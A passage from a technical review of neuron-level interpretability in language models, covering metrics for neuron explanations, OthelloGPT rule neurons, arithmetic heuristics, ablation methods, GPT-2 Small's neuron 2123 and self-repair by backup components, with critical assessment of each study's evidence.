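| Intersection over union | Inputs with both, divided by inputs with either | 40/70 = 0.57 |
| Accuracy | Share of all inputs predicted correctly | 970/1,000 = 0.97 |

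Accuracy is almost useless here, because a condition that never holds would score 0.95. The Matthews correlation avoids this problem:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{HC - FM}{\sqrt{(H+F)(H+M)(C+F)(C+M)}}$$

It is 1 for a perfect condition and 0 for one that does no better than chance. In the example it is 0.71.

These scores reduce each activation to yes or no. If the rule also predicts how strongly the neuron fires, the usual score is the share of variance explained,

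$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation on input $i$, $\hat a_i$ the prediction and $\bar a$ the average activation. An $R^2$ of 0.7 means that the predictions remove 70% of the squared error left by always guessing the average.

### Why the strongest activations mislead

The quickest way to guess a trigger is to collect the inputs that make a neuron fire most strongly and look for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes how this goes wrong in BERT, an early language model. In one dataset, the top sentences for unit 221 suggested that it responded to the meanings of song titles. Its top sentences in another dataset, 58,645 sentences drawn from Wikipedia-based question-answering data, had no connection with song titles. Many other units behaved the same way. Each list looked coherent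 by itself, so someone who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

A list of top inputs also leaves out every input that has the shared property but doesn't activate the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that asking people whether the top inputs fit a description measures only recall. In their example, a neuron fires on pets, and six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall because they fit every picture that activates the neuron. Precision is only 0.5 for "animal", but it is perfect for "dog", which is too narrow because it misses the cat. Intersection over union is perfect only for "pet".

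They then tested 18 scores on real neurons whose correct descriptions they knew or could estimate from labelled data. One test removed the correct label from a random half of the inputs that had it, which makes the description too narrow. The other doubled the number of labelled inputs by adding the label to wrong ones, which makes the description too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. Recall never fell when the description became too broad, and precision fell for only 46% of neurons when it became too narrow. F1, intersection over union and ordinary (Pearson) correlation were among the five scores that passed both tests. The Matthews correlation is the same as the Pearson correlation when the neuron's firing and the condition are both treated as yes or no.

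Even a good scoring measure can fail on a badly chosen sample. To reduce labelling, studies of language models have often scored descriptions on a sample of half top-activating and half random inputs. On such samples, correlation detected an overly broad description for only 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% on an even sample. The problem is worst for neurons that rarely fire.

In the first layer, researchers can sometimes read a neuron's trigger from the weights instead of choosing texts to find it. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used six attention heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely over the preceding text. Their combined output is close to a weighted sum over the tokens in that text, so Gibson could calculate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise or lower a neuron's input. For neuron 704, "UK", "favour" and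 "centre" raise it, while "color", "center" and "program" lower it, so the neuron evidently distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method needs one ordinary text to set the scale of the attention, but that text doesn't have to activate the neuron. It also relies on several approximations, and Gibson fixed the current token as " the". The result is a weighted sum rather than a logical condition, since enough British spellings can outweigh a few American ones.

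### Rules in OthelloGPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of random legal moves. Nobody gave it the rules, but over 99% of its predicted moves are legal.

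Earlier researchers had found that the model's residual stream encodes the state of the board. From the end of layer 4, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the stream) can classify a square as empty, the current player's, or the opponent's with over 99% accuracy. They had also found individual neurons that seemed to follow rules about the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such neurons.

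Singh and colleagues described each position by 320 yes/no features, five per square. Three record whether the square is "mine", "theirs" or empty, and the other two record whether it was just played and whether its disc was just flipped. For each neuron, they fitted a regression tree to positions from 6,000 games. The fitting procedure finds the feature that best separates high activations from low ones, splits the positions by that feature, and repeats this within each group. They allowed up to four splits in a row, so each tree had at most 16 final groups, called leaves. The tree's prediction for a position is the average activation in its leaf.

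To turn a tree into a formula, they divided its leaves into "on" and "off", choosing the cutoff that made the values within each set as similar as possible. The answers along the path to each "on" leaf form an AND, and the neuron's trigger is the OR of these ANDs. They then simplified the result, for example by replacing "not theirs and not empty" with "mine". One such AND is "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine". The three squares lie on a diagonal, so when this condition holds, a disc played on C0 would trap the one on D1.

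In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Layers 5 and 6, which compute legal moves, had more such neurons than the earlier layers, which compute the board state. The trees did better than lasso regression, which predicts the activation from a weighted sum of a few features. A weighted sum can't express an AND, so the trees' advantage supports the idea that the neurons respond to combinations of features. The trees also did better than RIPPER, an established rule-learning algorithm.

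A tree might still pick a square only because it is often occupied at the same time as the one that matters. Singh and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's input weights with the probe directions to see which squares the neuron reads. The trees matched the weights better than the other two methods did.

Knowing when a neuron fires is not enough to know what effect it has. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons that best matched "G2 was just flipped". Two wrote "G2 is theirs" into the residual stream, as expected, while the other two did something else related to G2.

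Replacing the activations of the well-described neurons with the trees' predictions, one layer at a time, left the model still able to predict legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons or setting their activations to their averages sharply reduced its performance, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to the model's predictions.

This doesn't show that each formula names the right pattern, so they also ran a more specific test. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They picked one pattern at random as the target and used the other as a control. They then set to zero every neuron whose formula was true of the target pattern. If the formulas are right, this should hurt the model's prediction for the square when only the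 target pattern makes the move legal, and do little when only the control pattern does. The results for the 48 squares outside the central sixteen were as follows:

| Effect on the square's prediction | Legal by the target pattern | Legal by the control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
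| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The damage is clearly selective, though how selective depends on the measure. The tenfold difference applies only to near-total collapses, while the average fall in logit is less than three times as large. Including the squares next to the centre weakens the contrast. In about two thirds of the target cases, the square kept more than a tenth of its probability, so something besides the ablated neurons must also support the move. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that the model has other mechanisms they are missing.

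Othello is close to ideal for this method because its rules give a complete list of the facts that could matter, and a short program can label every position correctly. These facts also match what the model stores. When Singh and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the stream and trained a new probe, its accuracy fell to 33%, chance for three options, so the stream held no second copy of the board for neurons to read. Legality is an OR of ANDs, because a move is legal if any one of several lines meets a list of requirements. Researchers have also used decision trees to describe a transformer's neurons on 2-SAT, a logic problem that also suits the method.

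Language has none of these advantages. Nobody has a list of the features that a language model tracks, and labelling a property such as "the sentence looks complete" takes judgment, which may be wrong. If the real trigger isn't on the researcher's list, a tree will use listed features that correlate with it and may still score well. Even in Othello, more than half the neurons in layer 5 scored below 0.7. Some may need an AND of five or more conditions, which a tree with four questions can't represent. Others may respond to graded quantities or work only as part of a group.

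### Neurons that do arithmetic by rules of thumb

A program can compute the answers to arithmetic problems and many of the problems' features. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four language models prompts such as "226 - 68 =" and looked for the neurons responsible for the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. They patched neurons one at a time and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to largely preserve the model's answers.

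Many of these neurons have recognisable triggers. Some fire when one of the operands, or the result, is in a certain range. Others fire for a particular remainder (for example, when the first number is even) or pattern of digits. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range.

No single rule of this kind gives the answer, but several together can. For 226 − 68, the real neuron could be combined with two hypothetical ones, the first promoting numbers that end in 8 and the second promoting numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves remainder 2. All three neurons therefore promote only 158, which gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

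To match neurons with heuristics, they recorded each neuron's activation for every pair of operands from 0 to 300. If a heuristic applied to $k$ of these problems, they took the $k$ problems on which the neuron was most active and counted a match if the heuristic applied to more than 60% of them. Precision and recall are equal because both sets contain $k$ problems. For heuristics about the result, they first multiplied each activation by the logit that the neuron's output weights give to the correct answer, so the match depends on both when the neuron activates and how strongly it promotes that answer.

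With this test, they classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. However, the 60% threshold is much easier to reach for some heuristics than for others. Half of all problems have an even first operand, so a neuron unaffected by parity would overlap by about 50% with a heuristic for even first operands. For a heuristic that covers one problem in a hundred, the chance overlap is 1%. They also drew the categories from the neurons' activation patterns, so a high match rate is less surprising.

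Ablation gives more independent support. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. They say the drop wasn't larger because other heuristics still support the right answer and some neurons don't fire on all the problems their heuristic covers. (They call the second effect low recall, but it is low precision if the heuristic is treated as a prediction of when the neuron fires.) Ablating neurons from all the heuristics that apply to a problem reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number from heuristics that don't apply.

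The heuristics explain the model's mistakes less well. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to the ones it got right. The neurons' total push towards the correct answer was only slightly lower on the problems it got wrong.

A trigger fitted to sums written in digits may not hold in other settings. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama models on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. It identified the important neurons separately for each format and kept those shared by all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, with the attention heads and earlier layers left intact, the shared neurons in the later layers were nearly enough for addition and subtraction. Ablating these neurons quickly destroyed performance. When the model solved a problem in one format but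 failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run fixed over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons fixed almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that neurons perform arithmetic in largely the same way across formats. The evidence for this is stronger for the neurons themselves than for their rules. Using the 60% test, they assigned each shared neuron to one or more families of heuristics in each format. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same families in all three formats, with rates from 54% for addition to 20% for multiplication, though the overlap was still far greater than chance would produce. The mismatches may partly reflect the test, since a neuron near the threshold can gain or lose a label after a small change in its activations. But a rule such as "fires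 when the result is between 150 and 180" is supposed to hold however the problem is written, and for many of these neurons nobody has shown that it does.

The same triggers can also fit a different account of how a model does arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models process the units, tens and hundreds digits in separate circuits. In a small qualitative study of neurons from these circuits in Llama 3 8B, many had patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues found. The paper suggests that the heuristics may be pieces of a digit-by-digit procedure. A neuron that fires when the result ends in 8 would fit either account. Deciding between them requires knowing how the neurons work together, which a list of individual triggers doesn't show.

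### Predicting when an ablation changes the answer

A neuron may fire on a class of problems but affect the answer on only a few of them. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) therefore presents MechaRule, a method that looks for a condition that predicts when ablating a unit will flip the model's answer from right to wrong or wrong to right, rather than when the unit fires.

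The paper uses "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the MLP layer's output vector. Coordinate $j$ is $\sum_k a_k v_{k,j}$, with no nonlinearity applied to the sum. The sum runs over every hidden neuron in the layer, so a rule for one coordinate is not a rule for any single hidden neuron.

MechaRule first learns a rough rule that separates the problems a model solves from those it gets wrong. The rule's features come from a short starting list and from a language model, which proposes features such as "first operand divisible by 3". The rule divides the test problems into those it covers and those it doesn't. MechaRule then shortlists coordinates with a gradient-based attribution method and searches them for strong ones. A coordinate is strong if replacing it with its average flips at least 20% of the answers in either set of problems.

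Testing every coordinate separately would be slow, so MechaRule tests groups. It replaces each coordinate in a group with its average and counts the flipped answers. If the upper end of the confidence interval for the flip rate is below 20%, it discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in two and tests each half, continuing until it reaches single coordinates. In the ideal case, the number of tests needed to find $k$ strong coordinates among $N$ candidates grows as $k\log(N/k) + k$. For 16 strong coordinates among 65,536, that is on the order of 200 tests instead of 65,536.

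In layer 4 of Qwen2-7B, for example, replacing a group of 475 coordinates left the model with almost no correct answers. Replacing one half of the group reduced accuracy only to a little over 80%. Replacing the other half had almost the full effect, mostly because of one coordinate. Replacing that coordinate alone could reduce accuracy to 3% or less.

The group search works only if a strong coordinate's effect remains visible when its whole group is ablated. To find out how often this fails, Sovrano and colleagues also ran an exhaustive search, testing every shortlisted coordinate separately, for one starting rule per model and direction. The table shows the share of strong coordinates from the exhaustive search that the group search also found, and the number of ablations the group search used as a percentage of the number in the exhaustive search.

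| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Found, right to wrong | Cost | Found, wrong to right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 120 of 160 | 1.96% | 11 of 168 | 1.46% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 38 of 38 | 2.63% | 3 of 23 | 0.42% |
| GPT-J | 2.0% | 298 of 398 | 4.06% | 10 of 16 | 0.41% |

The group search is good at finding coordinates that a correct answer depends on. It found all 89 that flipped at least half of the answers in one of the sets. But it found only 24 of the 207 coordinates whose removal corrects a mistake. One likely reason is that ablating a large group damages the calculation too much for any wrong answer to become right.

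For each strong coordinate, MechaRule then learns a rule from some of the problems and scores it on the rest. A rule counts as good if its Matthews correlation is at least 0.70 and it applies to at least 0.5% of the problems. MechaRule learned a good rule for 114 of the 135 coordinates found in Qwen2-7B (84%), 12 of the 40 in Qwen2-1.5B (30%), and 115 of the 310 in GPT-J (37%).

The figure of 114 for Qwen2-7B calls for caution. When Sovrano and colleagues selected and scored the rules on all the data together, only 41 of the model's 135 coordinates passed. Rules normally look better on the data used to choose them, so we would expect more than 114 to pass, just as the number for GPT-J rose from 115 to 224. GPT-J's result has a different weakness, because the model solves only 2% of the problems and its right-to-wrong rules describe only those. The results also depend on the replacement value.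 When the search used the observed activation closest to the average, the number of Qwen2-7B coordinates with any rule fell from 135 to 50.

For every correct answer in all three models, at least one of the coordinates could make it wrong. For 73% of the errors in Qwen2-7B, at least one coordinate could correct the answer. This isn't a method for fixing errors, because an error counts as corrected if any of the coordinates works.

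The strongest coordinates were also unexpectedly early in the network. In Qwen2-7B, 42 of the top 50 were in layers 3 and 4, whereas the gradient-based ranking put none of its top 50 in those layers and 37 in layer 27, close to the output. Nikankin and colleagues had concentrated on later layers because the answer becomes readable there. The two findings are compatible, since a calculation can depend on early coordinates that don't yet contain its answer. But if replacing a coordinate ruins nearly every answer, the model may need that coordinate for arithmetic in general, so the effect is weak evidence for a specific rule.

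Conditions can also describe activations instead of inputs. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of statements of the form "this unit has this activation" that keeps a model's output the same when the prompt changes. The units come from a replacement model, an approximation of Gemma-2-2B made of parts that are easier to interpret. On a sentiment task, fixing an average of 1.5 units preserved the output on 92% of the altered prompts. However, the method fixes each unit at 6.5 times the highest recorded activation, and at such values a unit may force an output that it would never determine in normal use.

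### Descriptions in words and neurons with several triggers

For ordinary text, researchers usually ask a language model to describe the trigger in words, without using a fixed list of features. A second model uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Most of these methods produce one description per neuron. If a neuron has several unrelated triggers, that description will either cover only one of them and have low recall, or be too vague and have low precision.

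*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes each of a neuron's triggers separately, which amounts to an OR of conditions in plain English. GPT-4o first drafts broad descriptions from texts that strongly activate the neuron, then breaks them into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining condition for up to five rounds, proposing eight versions per round and keeping the highest-scoring one.

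Liu and colleagues applied this to four layers in each of three models:

| Model | Triggers per neuron | Correlation before rewriting | Correlation after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting helped in every layer. But a correlation of 0.5 means the description accounts for only about a quarter of the variance, even after the best linear rescaling. For the well-described neurons in OthelloGPT, the figure was above 70%. The table also doesn't show how much separating the triggers helps, because both columns use separate descriptions. Liu and colleagues use only examples to compare their descriptions with those from an earlier single-description method.

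The number of triggers may not be typical of these models either. Liu and colleagues studied the 200 neurons in each layer that fire most often, and these may well have more triggers than others. The count also depends on how finely one divides meanings. For neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama, the method found three triggers: familiar words with altered spelling, irregular strings of letters, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants. These could reasonably be counted as a single trigger, "odd spelling".

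Separating triggers can also lose some of them. For neuron 8893 in the same layer, the first draft mentioned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", along with comments and faulty code. Six descriptions remained after clustering. Three concerned the "#" symbol or the start of a comment, and none mentioned calculation.

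## Testing whether a neuron causes the output or only signals it

Even a complete description of what triggers a neuron doesn't show that the model needs it. In work on image classifiers, DeepMind (2018) assessed interpretability and importance separately, judging a neuron's interpretability from the pictures that activated it and its importance from how much performance fell when it was deleted. An interpretable neuron can contribute little to performance. For example, neuron 2123 in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small fires very regularly in a recognisable situation, but the model does almost as well without it.

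### Neuron 2123 and its seven opposites

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) investigated which tokens need the nonlinear part of an MLP layer. Balogh ran GPT-2 Small on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted the best single linear function from the last MLP layer's inputs to its outputs, and measured how far the real output was from the linear prediction at each token. Where the gap was small, a linear function could have replaced the layer.

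Balogh then compared how often each neuron fired on the quarter of tokens with the smallest gap (near-linear) and the 5% with the largest (highly nonlinear), counting an activation above 0.1 as firing. Neuron 2123 fired on 0.4% of the near-linear tokens and 80.7% of the highly nonlinear ones. Seven other neurons fired on 75–99% of the near-linear tokens and 16–26% of the highly nonlinear ones. Balogh calls these seven the consensus neurons and 2123 the exception handler.

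The table below sorts tokens by how many of the seven neurons fire. The last column shows how zeroing the *whole* layer's output at those tokens affects the model's perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 32 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 32 equally likely tokens.

| Consensus neurons firing | Share of tokens | How often 2123 fires | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
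|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The layer matters about four times as much when none of the seven neurons fire as when all do, and neuron 2123 distinguishes the two cases almost perfectly. A natural interpretation is that the model follows a rule of using the layer's full processing when the usual neurons don't fire. At one point Balogh describes 2123 as triggering that processing.

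Zeroing neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every level of consensus, and forcing it on when the consensus neurons agreed had no measurable effect. Balogh therefore concludes that the neuron is diagnostic rather than causal, which makes it an indicator neuron. Balogh compares it to a display of the vote count, which can be removed without changing the election result.

Part of the rule is impossible because all the neurons in an MLP layer read the same residual stream at the same time. Neuron 2123 cannot receive the outputs of the seven consensus neurons, and no other neuron in the layer can receive its output. It therefore can't monitor a vote or trigger processing elsewhere in the layer, and can only add its own output vector to the residual stream.

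### How sharp the switch is

Balogh calls the relation between neuron 2123 and the seven consensus neurons "a hard IF/ELSE in the learned weights" because 2123 is 93–98% mutually exclusive with each of them. This figure is the percentage of tokens on which only one neuron of a pair fires, out of all tokens on which at least one does. For example, at least one of neurons 2 and 2123 fires on 429,427 tokens, and both fire on 18,259, so they are 95.7% mutually exclusive.

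Their exclusivity is high mostly because neuron 2123 fires rarely, on 11.3% of tokens, compared with 78.3% for neuron 2. If the two fired independently, they would fire together on about 44,200 tokens, and their exclusivity would still be 89%.

A more informative measure is the share of neuron 2123's firings during which neuron 2 is also active. This is 32% (18,259 of about 56,500), compared with 78% over all tokens. The two neurons therefore have a strong tendency not to fire together, but a hard IF/ELSE rule would put the share close to zero. For the other consensus neurons, the share ranges from 15% (neuron 1831, which fires on 69% of all tokens) to 40% (neuron 2600, which fires on 57%). Neuron 2123 nearly always fires when all seven consensus neurons are silent, but this is so rare that it accounts for only about 19% of 2123's firings.

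To test whether firing rates alone could produce the pattern, Balogh ran 1,000 trials, each with seven randomly chosen neurons that fire often and one that fires rarely. In 220 of them, the average exclusivity was higher than that of the real neurons, so high exclusivity is not distinctive. The gradient was much more distinctive. The real exception neuron's firing rate varies by 94.3 percentage points between no consensus and full consensus, while the largest difference in any random trial was 53.5 points.

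This control is still easier to pass than it looks. The eight real neurons were chosen from 3,072 because their firing changed most with the layer's nonlinearity, falling in seven and rising in one. Neurons chosen for tracking the same quantity will also correlate with each other, but the neurons in the random trials were not chosen this way. A fairer comparison would repeat the whole selection elsewhere. Balogh's survey of the other layers comes close to this and found at most three consensus neurons in any of them, so the last layer does seem unusual.

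The claim that the layer makes a binary "routing" decision rests partly on a classifier that used eight neurons to predict whether a token is in the top quarter for nonlinearity. The classifier was right 79.2% of the time when given only whether each neuron fired, and 78.8% when given the exact activations. Balogh infers that reducing activations to on or off loses essentially nothing. But always guessing that a token is outside the top quarter would be right 75% of the time, and both versions of the classifier improve on this by about four points. Their similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence for Balogh's inference.

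The results also depend on how firing is defined. Balogh's *Darkness Visible*, which followed a month later, reports that 2123 fires on 70.9% of tokens at a threshold of 0.1, compared with 11.3% in the first paper. *Darkness Visible* counts activations more than 0.1 away from zero in either direction. GPT-2's nonlinearity, the GELU, dips to about −0.17, so many slightly negative values count as firing. This could explain the gap at 0.1, but not the gap at a threshold of 1.0, which only positive activations can pass. At that threshold, the first paper reports 6.2% and the second 11.3%, for the same model and the same kind of text. Under the broader definition, five of the seven consensus neurons fire about as often when 2123 fires as they do in general, so their opposition to 2123 nearly disappears.

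*Darkness Visible* also argues that the layer does harm when consensus is high. When all seven neurons fire, the layer lowers the probability of the correct next token by 2 percentage points on average, and Balogh suggests that skipping it for such tokens would improve predictions. But in the first paper, removing the layer raised perplexity by 10.1% even at full consensus. The two results are compatible because perplexity rises sharply when the correct token gets a very low probability. Suppose that the correct tokens at two positions have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 with the layer, and 0.7 and 0.02 without it. Removing the layer raises the average probability from 0.30 to 0.36, but it also raises perplexity from 4.5 to 8.5. The layer also helps when measured by top predictions. At full consensus, it makes the correct token the top prediction in 7,674 cases and displaces it in 3,530.

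The pattern did not replicate in two larger models, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. In Medium, neuron 2123 fired on about 2% of tokens however many of the supposed consensus neurons were active. Large showed a mild gradient. But Balogh tested neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small, and those numbers refer to unrelated neurons in separately trained models. The test in Medium also used layer 11, which is the last layer in Small but a middle layer in Medium. These results therefore provide very little evidence about whether the larger models have their own exception neuron, and Balogh leaves the search for one to future work. A control on an untrained GPT-2 Small, in which neuron 2123 fired about 78% of the time at every level of consensus, has the same weakness.

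### Do "knowledge neurons" store facts?

A better-known claim about single neurons is that some of them store particular facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients, a refined form of attribution, to find neurons in BERT that seemed to do this, and called them knowledge neurons. Balogh tested the claim by applying their method to the same layer as before, the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. The test used 20 prompts that each call for a fact, such as a capital city or the chemical symbol for gold, and selected the 20 neurons with the highest attribution for each prompt.

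Eight neurons appeared in the lists for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, whereas neurons that stored facts should differ from fact to fact. On average, 7.3 neurons in each list were among the 27 that *Darkness Visible* names as the layer's routing program, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Balogh concedes that chance is too weak a baseline, because attribution selects influential neurons and the 27 are influential by definition. The recurrence of the same neurons across unrelated facts is better evidence.

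Zeroing each prompt's 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Many of these neurons make common words such as "the" and "a" more likely, so zeroing them helps when the answer is a word like "Paris". In five attempts, copying the neurons' activations from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another never changed the answer to the first country's capital. Balogh treats this experiment only as an illustration because it is so small.

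Another experiment tested whether the rest of the layer's neurons could supply the answer alone. It added up their contributions for 160 factual prompts and checked where the correct token ranked. The token reached the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly phrases that leave little choice of next word, like "300,000 km per second". For "The capital of France is", "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

These results are good evidence that attribution, at least in this layer, finds neurons that matter to nearly every prediction rather than neurons that hold a particular fact. They don't show that GPT-2 has no knowledge neurons, because the model could retrieve facts in earlier MLP layers and pass them along in the residual stream. They also may not apply to BERT, the model Dai and colleagues studied, which differs from GPT-2 in reading text in both directions. Balogh acknowledges both limitations.

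Balogh makes the stronger claim that the neurons direct information, like highway signs, instead of storing it. Ablating neuron 2123 produced no evidence that it directs anything, which makes this claim harder to accept. The idea that these neurons make common words more likely explains the same results with fewer assumptions.

A model can also store a fact in neurons without depending on any one of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. If deleting such a neuron doesn't change the answer, that may be because others do the same job.

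### When a backup hides a neuron's work

Ablation can therefore also make the opposite error, where a neuron that helps cause the output looks like an indicator. For example, the invented question-mark neuron from the first section has activation $N=\max(0,a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are its two input signals. On a complete question both signals are 1, and the logit difference is +2 with the neuron and −1 without it.

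Now add a backup neuron in a later layer. It reads the same two signals and also has an input weight of −2 on whatever the first neuron wrote, so its activation is $\max(0,a+b-1-2N)$. It pushes the question mark just as hard. On a complete question, the results are:

| Ablated | First neuron's activation | Backup's activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| First neuron | 0 | 1 | +2 |
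| Backup | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The first neuron produces the question mark in the intact model, but ablating it changes nothing because the backup, no longer suppressed, produces the question mark instead. The backup never fires on ordinary text, its gradient is zero, and ablating it has no effect. The same would be true of a neuron that had nothing to do with punctuation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score computed one component at a time in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

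This kind of compensation, called self-repair, happens in real models. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary", largely because three attention heads copy the name to the output. The logit difference between the two names is 2.57. When Gong and colleagues ablated all three heads, the difference changed by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensated for most of the loss. Ablating the three heads and the backups together had an effect 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

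Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating each component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and ranking components by how much the effect grows. In the invented example, ablating the backup has an effect of 0 at first and 3 once the first neuron is gone. In GPT-2 Small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. The ranking depends on removing the right components, so a researcher must already know the main mechanism before looking for its backups. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three heads that did similar damage to the model, the 94% fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing.

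Compensation for an ablated neuron can occur without another component switching on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains it by a counterweight, a component that opposes another one all the time. If one neuron adds 4 to the correct answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1, ablating the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4.

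The two explanations make different predictions about partial ablation. As the activation of the invented neuron falls from 1 to 0, its backup stays inactive until the halfway point, then begins to rise. A counterweight changes in proportion from the start. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true/false judgments in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They varied the activation of the main neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the judgment. For 68 of the 81, the contribution had a slope reliably different from zero, and straight lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between fairly well. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed on the main neurons' signal. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line, and the lines hold only within the range of activations that occurs naturally.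 Seven of ten heads in GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit also behaved like counterweights, which is evidence against dormant backups in the circuit that made them well known.

Both kinds of response may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one by one from Pythia-410M. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and other heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less. By the tenth removal, hardly any suppression was left.

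One possible reason neuron 2123 seems not to matter is that other neurons in the same layer already promote the same words. A backup neuron could not switch on in response to its removal, because 2123 is in the last MLP layer and no neuron comes after it. *Darkness Visible* groups 2123 with four neurons that are active on at least 90% of the tokens where it fires, and all five promote words such as "the", "in" and "and". When Balogh zeroed the five together, perplexity rose by 2.4% at low consensus, fell by 0.4% at high consensus, and rose by 0.2% overall. So the group has a measurable effect where 2123 tends to fire, although 2123 alone does not. It is unclear how much of that effect comes from 2123. One way to find out would be to zero the other four neurons first, then measure how much zeroing 2123 adds.

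Perplexity may also be a poor measure of this neuron's effect. Neuron 2123 is one of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues selected in GPT-2 Small, which work mainly by changing the model's confidence. If a neuron makes some predictions slightly better and others slightly worse, its effects can cancel out in an average over half a million tokens. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-2 Small predicts ordinary text about as well without 2123, but it doesn't show that the neuron has no effect on any prediction.

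The same caution applies to the rest of the routing program. Besides the five neurons in the group with 2123, it has ten that supposedly suppress wrong candidates and five that detect boundaries such as paragraph breaks. Zeroing the ten raised perplexity by 1.3%, zeroing the five boundary detectors lowered it by 0.3%, and zeroing all twenty raised it by 2.1%. In the first paper, removing the whole layer raised it by 16.9%, so the neurons that are easiest to name account for only a small part of the layer's effect on perplexity.

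### A single neuron that carries much of a decision

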